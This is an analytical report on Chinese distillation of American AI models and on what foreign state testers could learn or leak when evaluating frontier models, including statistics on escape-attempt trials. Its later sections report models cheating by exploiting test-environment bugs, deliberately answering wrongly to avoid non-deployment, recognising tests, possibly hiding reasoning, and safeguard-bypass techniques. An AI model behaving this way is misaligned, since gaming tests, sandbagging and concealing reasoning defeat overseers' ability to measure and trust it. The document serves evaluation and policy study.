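On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and thought the Chinese government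 was probably aware of it. In February, according to Fox News, Anthropic had said it had no evidence that the government was coordinating the campaigns. Both statements could be true, since the government could have known about the campaigns without directing them.

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The web edition gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. That total comes from Anthropic's February account and its June accusation that operators linked to Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's claims. SCSP warns that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. The June figure also overlaps in time with the 151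 million in the September account, so adding the two would probably count some exchanges twice.

Other American companies have made similar accusations but have given fewer figures. Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had systematically harvested ChatGPT's outputs.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Beijing also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

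Another reply is that everyone distils. The technique is common, but that doesn't show whether the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who made this point about the June accusation and said Anthropic wanted to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Tom's Hardware cites a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used several models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so nobody needed a false account to use it.

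### The dates in the agencies' account

Public release dates contradict part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, so it can't have used those models to train the original V3 or R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave.

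The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025. That could account for some of the models on the list, but it wouldn't explain how R1 could have learned from GPT-5, because DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before GPT-5 was released.

The original releases matter most to the argument because they convinced many people that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders on a small budget. The agencies objected that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data that DeepSeek got by distillation. That could still be true if DeepSeek copied GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are on the list and were available in time. OpenAI says DeepSeek did harvest its outputs. The other eight models on the list can't support the objection because they weren't available in time.

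The mistake gives readers a reason to be careful with the agencies' other claims, most of which are much harder to check. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, and Anthropic's evidence of later copying doesn't depend on the mistaken claim.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies inferred that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale indicates how much effort the companies made, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic has made the weaker claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company couldn't precisely quantify them.

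Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and it argues that China's rapid progress would seem like weaker evidence that those controls have failed if people knew how much of it came from distillation. That is a reason to want an independent measurement, though Anthropic's claim may still be right.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them. But Chan (2026) said they "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese laboratories, because distillation can improve a model only so much. He pointed to real engineering advances, such as a DeepSeek method that reduces the computing needed to process long texts, which Z.ai and others have adopted. He thought Chinese companies had stayed close behind through efficiency,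 smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. Chan spoke before Anthropic published its September figures, which were much larger than those he had seen.

Chan's examples don't settle the matter either, because a company could depend heavily on both a more efficient design, which makes a model cheaper to train and run, and distillation, which gives it skills.

Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". A laboratory that hasn't built its own training process for some ability can improve quickly by distilling the model that is best at it. But most distillation is routine data processing, in which a company uses a model to refine material it already has, and several models could do that work. On this view, the same million exchanges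 might help one laboratory a great deal and another very little.

Changes in the gap between the two countries' best models are weak evidence against the agencies' view. By SCSP's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns the agencies describe, or at their very start. But earlier copying may have gone undetected, and the point values are approximate readings of a chart. SCSP concludes that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

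Copied models may also look better than they are. Michael Kratsios said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Open models' weaker results on private benchmarks would fit this, though tuning the models to the public tests would have the same effect.

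Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this with the models in question, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

### What 10,000 exchanges could transfer

If a Chinese team tested an unreleased American model and took home the records of 10,000 exchanges, it would have one exchange for every 1,600 in the February campaigns. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, a rate that would produce 10,000 in about five minutes.

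A 2025 experiment makes the test look much less harmless than that comparison does. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training roughly doubled the model's score on a hard high-school mathematics contest. By this standard, 10,000 exchanges would be ten times as many as someone copying a model needs.

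An earlier study suggests the opposite. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily.

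Sample size doesn't explain the difference. Ten thousand test exchanges of 5,000 tokens each would total 50 million tokens, well within the range where Gudibande and colleagues found that models mostly copied style.

The students were very different, however. The 2023 models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters and had learned much less before the experiment. Alibaba's model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, so the 1,000 examples probably taught it little new mathematics but showed it how to use what it knew by working for longer and checking its steps. The examples also contained reasoning as well as answers, on demanding problems that the researchers had selected from about 59,000. They were meant to teach a narrow ability, while the 2023 study tried to copy a general assistant.

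A small sample of answers can therefore bring out an ability that the student model nearly has, but it can't supply large amounts of missing knowledge. A model that hasn't stored the details of a particular industrial controller won't learn them from 1,000 examples about other controllers.

The newest evidence from 2026 suggests that test-sized samples could matter. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce large improvements in coding, reasoning and work as an agent, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. Anthropic doesn't give a figure, so the number of exchanges could be a million or a thousand.

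Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which carries over between fields. This seems to conflict with the 2023 result that gains were mostly confined to the subjects in the data, perhaps because Anthropic studied the copying of reasoning from today's models and the 2023 researchers used an early chatbot's answers. If Anthropic is right, a host couldn't protect a model's cyber ability just by limiting a test to harmless subjects. The company hasn't said how many exchanges this took, so the finding may not apply to a sample as small as a test's.

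Chinese laboratories now have models strong enough to benefit from training on small samples of another model's answers. SCSP cites index scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A laboratory that close to the leader probably lacks particular skills more than general knowledge.

A normal safety test limits what a copier can get from it, because testers repeat each question to measure how often the model succeeds. If they ask 500 questions 20 times each, they use all 10,000 exchanges but cover only 500 different problems. If the model is working as an agent and each task takes 50 exchanges, the 10,000 exchanges cover 200 attempts at perhaps a few dozen tasks. The copier could keep the best attempt at each task, but would still have far less variety than the 1,000 problems in the 2025 experiment. A team that asked 10,000 different questions would learn less about how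 reliably the model does anything, and a watchful host might question its purpose.

The test sample would also be more valuable than the same number of exchanges with a public product if the model were new or unavailable to the public. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that copiers care a lot about having the latest model. Anthropic says it hasn't seen any attempts to distil Mythos 5, which isn't available to the public. The records of a foreign test might be the rival's only sample of a model like that.

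Testers may also work with safeguards off. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards got in the way, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's best model. The Tribune reports that an American government testing centre later judged the resulting model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Copying may not have been the main reason for its abilities. But testing Fable 5's successor with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible would give a rival the data that Zhipu failed to get, on the subject where a few hundred good examples could do the most harm.

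A test can also help a copier without providing any training data, because testers could use some of their queries to look for an extraction technique that also works on the public product. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, about as many as in the hypothetical test, each using a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques to launch a larger campaign.

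### Whether the defences work

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced new defences against distillation. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these defences have reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

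Anthropic made it harder to move hidden reasoning between accounts, added a filter to detect attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue as a result, and some honest developers had to update their software.

Even if a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 99% of its exchanges, the higher figure, about 1.5 million would remain, or 150 times the hypothetical test. At 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns together. Anthropic is also measuring its own success, and can count only the copying it detects. Copiers can still buy transcripts of legitimate users' conversations, which Tom's Hardware thinks will be hard to stop. They can also move to other developers, as Zhipu did, so the agencies recommended that developers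 share information about the campaigns. The agencies also recommended subtly altering answers to suspected copiers, which would be unsuitable for safety testers.

The defences may eventually provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. If distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, and the flow of reasoning has fallen as far as Anthropic says, their models should start to fall further behind during 2027. If they don't, either the companies have found other sources or they needed the data less than the agencies thought. It is too early to tell, because models released in late 2026 were probably trained on data from before October.

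The better the defences against copying work, the more a foreign test would give away. In July 2026, a Chinese laboratory could apparently get millions of examples of Claude's reasoning, so 10,000 more from a test of the same public model would have made almost no difference. If that supply has shrunk by 99%, raw reasoning from a test is more useful to a copier, and the host has more reason to worry about releasing it.

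## What each side learns about the other's capabilities and weaknesses

Even if a host stopped visiting testers from copying anything, they would go home knowing what the model had done. They could tell their government that the model had broken into a well-defended network in an afternoon, or that it had failed at something the government feared it could do. The host would also learn something from what the visitors asked.

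### The value of knowing that something works

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) argued that a general idea can be dangerous even without the details, and called this an idea hazard. One of his examples is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it.

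Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese laboratory could spend 40 units training a model to find flaws in industrial software, and that success would be worth 100. Its researchers think the project has a 20% chance of success, so they would expect to lose 20 and don't start. Then colleagues return from testing an American model that can find these flaws. The researchers still don't know how the Americans did it, and they may have worse chips, but they raise their estimate to 70%. They now expect to gain 30, so they go ahead.

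A test can also show a rival where to focus. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because there are countless ways to do harm and pointing an adversary to the most promising ones helps it, even if all of them are already public. If a model is poor at nine kinds of attack and excellent at a tenth, the rival learns to put its people on the tenth. Failures are useful too, since a laboratory with less computing power might sensibly abandon a project after seeing a much larger model fail at the same task.

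Refusing a test can also reveal information. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. If a host allowed tests of biology and persuasion but refused all tests of cyberattack skills, the visitors could guess that the model was good at them. To avoid this, the host would have to decide which subjects were off limits before it knew how well the model did on them.

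### What developers already announce

In the example, the laboratory would have started the project if its estimate had risen above 40% for any reason, and a public announcement might have raised it that far without a test.

Developers publish a lot about their models. They usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes its abilities, risks and testing. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, has separate parts on chemical and biological threats, cyberattack and autonomy, meaning how much the model can do without supervision. The part on autonomy includes a survey of Anthropic's staff and excerpts showing where the model fell short of the company's researchers and engineers.

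Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up over earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show whether the model could take over a well-defended network.

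AISI also publishes results on other dangerous subjects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. AISI took the published results from representative subsets of its tests.

Testers hold back details that would help someone repeat an attack. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and reported that the model had found an unknown flaw in a widely used database program and written a working attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* omits the technical details because some of the flaws the model found might still exist in systems in use. OpenAI said that Astra had also broken through a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's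 first model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability. OpenAI defines this as being able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A reader in Beijing can learn in outline what the leading American models do, but not how they do it. The reader may also doubt developers' claims, because companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, and Epoch AI tried to settle the question by collecting all the public evidence it could find. A tester with access to the model could settle it much faster. But a rival doesn't need certainty to begin a project, so confirming a public claim probably gives away less than revealing an ability the developer has not disclosed.

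A rival's early look at an unannounced ability harms the host more when the host's lead is short, and the lead in cyber ability has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### How the knowledge affects a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about what AI can do from openness about scientific methods and source code. Sharing methods and code helps more developers reach the frontier. Openness about capabilities helps outsiders prepare and lets a government see when it needs to step in, but Bostrom thought it might also make a race worse.

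Which effect is stronger would depend on what the test found, which nobody can know in advance. Bostrom worried that a developer might need to pause, for example to spend six months building controls for a finished system, but be unable to because a competitor was close behind. Suppose an American company needs those six months, and Washington believes that China is a year behind. The company has time to do the work. If American experts then test a private Chinese model and find that the gap is only three months, the company will be under pressure to skip the work. If they find that the gap is eighteen months, Washington has less reason to hurry.

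Each government is partly guessing about the other's AI. Axios described much of the American debate about Chinese AI as concerning "the risk of being surprised tomorrow". Outsiders know more about the models that Chinese companies have published. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. They can't test a model that a Chinese company hasn't released.

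Bostrom speculated in his 2011 paper that information may leak faster as the gap between two countries grows, and that a country may not be able to hide more than about one generation of weapons. If he is right, a leader that refuses all testers and races ahead may mostly bring forward the date when both countries have the technology.

### Knowing how a model fails

A capable red team will usually find some failures, such as a way past the safeguards or a kind of task on which the model makes mistakes that its users wouldn't notice. The team can report a flaw so that the developer can fix it, or keep quiet so that its own government can exploit it once the model is deployed.

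Whether a Chinese agency reports a flaw or keeps it secret depends partly on who relies on the model. If American hospitals and power companies use the model to watch for intruders, the agency would gain from knowing which intrusions the model tends to miss. It would have more reason to report the flaw if Chinese hospitals used the same model, but American companies ban Chinese customers. The agency has a stronger motive to report a way past the model's safeguards, because criminals could use that method to attack China.

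Friendly testers already have an arrangement for handling the flaws they find. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. It has also studied, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, how far the usual practice for software flaws would suit AI safeguards. Under that practice, the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the safeguards of the best-defended systems. A rival's experts might find a similar technique, and nothing would oblige them to announce it.

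Every prompt and answer passes through the host's computers, which gives it an important protection. If a visitor gets past the safeguards, the host can find the exchange in its records and repair the weakness, whatever the visitors report. Anthropic trained a new filter in much the same way after it learned of the bypass behind the June 2026 directive. But the host first has to recognise the important exchange among thousands of others. A visitor could also notice signs of a weakness, stop asking about it, and investigate further at home on the released product. And if the two sides hid the questions from the host to protect the testers' secrets, for instance by running the tests in a secure enclave, the host would have no record to search.

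A host could also check whether the visitors report what they find. It could leave 20 known flaws in the model and count how many they reported. If the host's own team of similar skill had found 13 and the visitors reported 12, the visitors would probably be reporting most of what they found. If they reported three, the host would have reason to suspect they were withholding some. Visitors who suspected the check could still report the ordinary flaws and keep the unusual ones to themselves.

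Developers publish some information about failures, but usually as totals. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, though OpenAI cautioned that the model's ability to recognise tests limits what such results can show. Beyond these totals, a tester would learn in which situations Astra misbehaves, which is far more useful to an attacker.

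### Russia's review of ArcSight

The closest software precedent is probably Russia's 2016 review of ArcSight, an American security program that gathers records of activity from across a network and alerts staff to signs of an attack. The Pentagon used ArcSight on many of its networks, including one that carries classified information. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) wanted to sell the program to Russian government bodies, but Russia required a review of its source code, the instructions that programmers write, before certifying it. Reuters revealed this in a report that Fortune published as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017).

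Echelon, a company with close ties to the Russian military, carried out the review for a Russian defence agency. Russia wanted to know whether American intelligence had hidden spy tools in the software. Paul Rosenzweig (2017), in *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, called this purpose "reasonable-sounding", at least nominally. HPE said that the reviewers worked under close supervision at one of its research centres outside Russia, took no code away and found no back doors.

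Six former American intelligence officials told Reuters that the source code review could help Moscow find weaknesses in ArcSight and so blind the US military to an attack. Some security experts thought that supervision did not remove the danger, because a reviewer can spot flaws in the code without taking a copy. In *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that an attacker could use any weakness against every ArcSight customer, not just the Pentagon.

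Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission. Echelon's directors had written in 2014 that the company found flaws in half the software it reviewed. At that rate, the ArcSight review had about an even chance of finding one. HPE had to trust Echelon to disclose any flaw it found, although Echelon was also an official laboratory for the FSB, Russia's security service.

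Nobody Reuters spoke to knew of a hack that the review had made possible. Alan Paller, who founded an institute that trains security analysts, said attackers would first have had to get past firewalls and other defences. But the lack of known harm is only weak evidence that the review was safe, because a state that had found a flaw would have used it quietly or saved it, and Reuters asked only about a year later.

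HPE did not tell the Pentagon agency that maintains the military's networks about the review, and military contracts did not require it to. The agency had not required its own source code review before buying ArcSight, so Russia had insisted on a closer look at the program than the Pentagon had. Among other companies, Cisco and SAP allowed Russian reviews, but Symantec refused because its chief executive feared that they would compromise its products, as Fortune (2017) reported. McAfee had allowed them but stopped.

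Congress responded with section 1655 of the defence authorisation act that became law in August 2018. The section requires the Pentagon's technology suppliers to say whether they have let certain foreign governments review the source code of products the Pentagon uses, but Congress did not ban the reviews.

Testers with only query access to a model would see less than Echelon did. The model's host could also record every question they asked, whereas HPE could not know what Echelon's reviewers noticed as they read. A model's flaws are harder to fix, though. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines, but a developer that blocks one way past a model's safeguards may leave similar ways open.

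### What the questions reveal about the tester

The host's record of the tester's questions shows what the tester's government is interested in. AISI says that state testers are uniquely able to build information about national security into their tests. Doing so improves the tests but exposes that information to whoever runs the model.

General test questions reveal little about the state asking them. AISI's cyber tests consist of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and The Decoder lists the subjects of the advanced ones, which include unpacking disguised malware. Any competent security team would want to test these subjects. But a state that wants to know whether a model threatens its own systems has to reveal something about those systems. If a Chinese team asked an American model to attack one manufacturer's railway signals, the host could infer that Chinese railways use that equipment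 and that somebody in Beijing thinks it is vulnerable.

Marking the model's answers can reveal more than the questions do. A published account of how a weapon works may contain a mistake that only specialists know about. If the testers' marking program accepts only answers that correct the mistake, and the program runs on the host's computers, the host learns the correction and learns that the testers' government knows it. The testers could avoid this by marking the answers at home, but they would have to take them out of the host's control, and a host that feared the answers could be used to copy its model would object.

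Testers can hide their real interests among decoy questions, but decoys leave room for fewer real ones. If nine out of ten questions in a 500-question test are decoys, only 50 are real.

Tests of agents are harder to disguise, because the agent explores a computer system that the testers have set up. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a Chinese team tested an American company's model this way, everything the agent read would pass through the company's computers, so the company could learn about the team without spying on it.

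The host can also learn the visiting team's elicitation techniques by seeing which prompts and tools get the best results from its model, and then use them itself. AISI found, for example, that agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A developer watching a skilled team would learn which ways of using that extra power worked best. Chinese experts who came to find out whether an American model was dangerous might therefore leave its owner better able to use it. They would reveal much less if they used public tools, such as the testing software that AISI publishes, but they might then miss abilities that their own methods would have brought out.

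### What testers on site could see

Visitors to a data centre could learn things they could not learn from the model's answers. Bucknall and colleagues warned that inspectors who came only to check a site's computing power might also see what kind of security systems protected it.

A rival that knew the number and type of chips could estimate how quickly the company could train its next model. Suppose an inspector walked past 40 rows of 25 cabinets, each holding 72 chips, for a total of 72,000. If each chip could sustain 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a plausible round figure, the site could do about 6 × 10²⁴ a day, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations would take around 80 days. Outsiders can sometimes make a rougher estimate from planning records and satellite photographs, so the visit might only improve a figure that the rival already had.

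Details about security could do more damage. Someone planning to steal a model's weights would want to know how the building controls entry, where the weights are stored and which network connections lead there. Visitors would also meet engineers and learn who is responsible for what, which would help an intelligence service choose whom to bribe or deceive. If the rival then stole the weights, limits on what testers could ask or record would no longer protect the model.

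Visiting experts could run most model tests from a terminal in an ordinary office, even in a third country, without entering a data centre. Inspectors would need to go inside only to check the hardware, for example to count chips under an agreement that limited them.

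## How much evidence is lost when access is narrowed

A host that fears these leaks can limit the testers' access by capping the number of questions, hiding the model's reasoning, leaving the safeguards on, or showing only the version it plans to sell. Each restriction makes the result less convincing to the government that sent the testers, but some remove far more evidence than others.

The loss also depends on what the testers find. If a Chinese team with only query access sees an American model break into a well-defended test network, it knows that the model can do it and doesn't need logits or weights to be sure. Ten failures show much less, because a better prompt or an eleventh attempt might have worked. A rival usually asks for a test because it wants reassurance, which is the hardest thing to get from narrow access, since failed queries can't prove that there is no danger.

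### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers give an agent 300 tasks, watch for attempts to break out of its sandbox, and see none. If the agent tries to escape in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, testers would have at most about a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials. If they see none, they can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so 100 such trials give about 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

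A bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. An agent given 100,000 tasks a day could attempt to escape 1,000 times daily and still be consistent with the test result. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without an escape attempt, far more than a host worried about copying would allow.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials were 20 attempts at each of 15 tasks. If the agent treats a given task in much the same way every time, the testers have in effect sampled only 15 situations, and the bound across situations rises to about 18%. If a host approves only a short list of tasks, allowing unlimited repeats may therefore add little evidence.

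Most importantly, the bound covers only inputs like those the testers tried. An agent trained to sabotage only files that mention a certain defence contractor will pass every trial, whether there are 300 or three million, if no test file mentions that contractor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very hard to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

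Testers can learn more from a small sample if they see the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply with the first word of a dangerous answer. Three hundred attempts would miss this 97% of the time, but a tester who can see that word's probability would find it on the first attempt. The host can show only some of the scores, which limits what testers learn about the model's design. Ten scores for each of 300 questions would be 3,000 numbers, far fewer than the 17 million or so (at least 4,096 by 4,096) needed to measure an internal width of 4,096. Seeing probabilities helps less with models that reason before they answer, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which can differ each time.

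### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the problem. Auditors can't try every input, so with query access they try the ones they can think of and miss the rest. The paper's remedy is white-box access, which covers weights, activations and fine-tuning, along with "outside-the-box" access to such things as code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

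White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because testers who can see inside a model can calculate which small changes to the input would push the output towards a failure. Such searches find strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that a person writing prompts would almost never find. Visiting testers can get some of this benefit without the host's help by developing attacks on an open model. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

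Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. With query access, testers can only compare its replies to conservative and liberal users and hope they asked the right questions. If they can also read its activations, they can train a small program to guess from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't keeping track of the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them, though the information might still be there in a form the program can't read. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect and say that nobody yet knows how to analyze large models thoroughly.

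Testers use fine-tuning to look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which carries out audits of this kind and would benefit from wider access. But researchers who see more merit in queries also don't think they are always enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it is less risky than deeper access. It also argues that the results reflect how a system would behave in practice, but that claim is weaker now because newer models can often distinguish tests from real use.

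### Switching the safeguards off

If the model refuses 300 dangerous requests with its safeguards on, the 1% bound applies only to how often it complies with similar requests, not to what it could do without the safeguards.

When the non-profit METR (2026), which evaluates leading AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June, it got both the final version and a "railfree" one. The case shows what a developer will give a trusted tester, but METR published no comparison of the two versions, so it is unclear how much the railfree one added.

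A strong red team can sometimes break a model's safeguards, for instance with an automated technique like the one from Britain's AI Security Institute, and get the same evidence as if the safeguards had been switched off. But when the team fails, nobody knows whether the model lacks the ability or the team couldn't get past the safeguards. Switching the safeguards off removes that doubt, and the host can limit the danger by switching off only those relevant to the test. For example, it can keep blocking questions about nerve agents while testers check whether the model escapes from its sandbox.

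### Reading the reasoning

Testers can't tell from scores alone whether a model is weak or deliberately doing badly. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could also examine the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

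Lucas Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation, wrote that the team had cut some longer extracts of reasoning from its report, along with details of what OpenAI had told it, and that the cuts did not affect its conclusions.

A year later, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made its test almost impossible to score. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In some attempts, the model exploited bugs in the test environment to reveal hidden tests or find the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it treated these attempts.

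| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A team that received only the automatic scores would have counted the cheats as successes and reported the highest of the three figures, which was at least 24 times the lowest. METR had the record of each attempt, so it could see that none of the three was reliable. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, but did not say how much of the cheating it could have spotted from the model's actions alone. Its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and a rival state would be slower to accept those scores.

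A model's reasoning can also show that it has recognised a test. Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being evaluated in 33% of runs in one experiment, according to eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test*. In another run, the model wrote wrong answers in a biology test because it had read that a high score would stop its deployment, and then reconsidered. Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo, reports a rate of only 1 to 2% for the same model in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, presumably on a different set of tests. He reports 20.6% for later experimental models. He also reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made it behave worse in secret, which, if true, means that ordinary tests make models look safer than they are.

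This evidence is useful only if models write down what they have noticed. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, because a model that is penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. Foreign testers would need to know how the developer had trained the model before they could trust its reasoning, and they couldn't learn that from the reasoning.

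Three hundred transcripts of raw reasoning would equal almost a third of the 1,000 examples that sharply improved Alibaba's model in the 2025 experiment. But the copying risk comes mainly from testers taking the transcripts home. Testers who read them on the host's premises and left with only notes would keep most of the evidence.

### What the developer already knows

Some evidence never appears in a model's answers, but the developer can state it in a sentence. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR did the same for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Among other things, OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique or tool known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

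Such statements reveal very little, and they address the tester's biggest worry, that someone at the company knows how to get more out of the model. A rival would trust them less than METR did, but they are still worth having, because a specific false statement is dangerous to make when a former employee could expose it years later.

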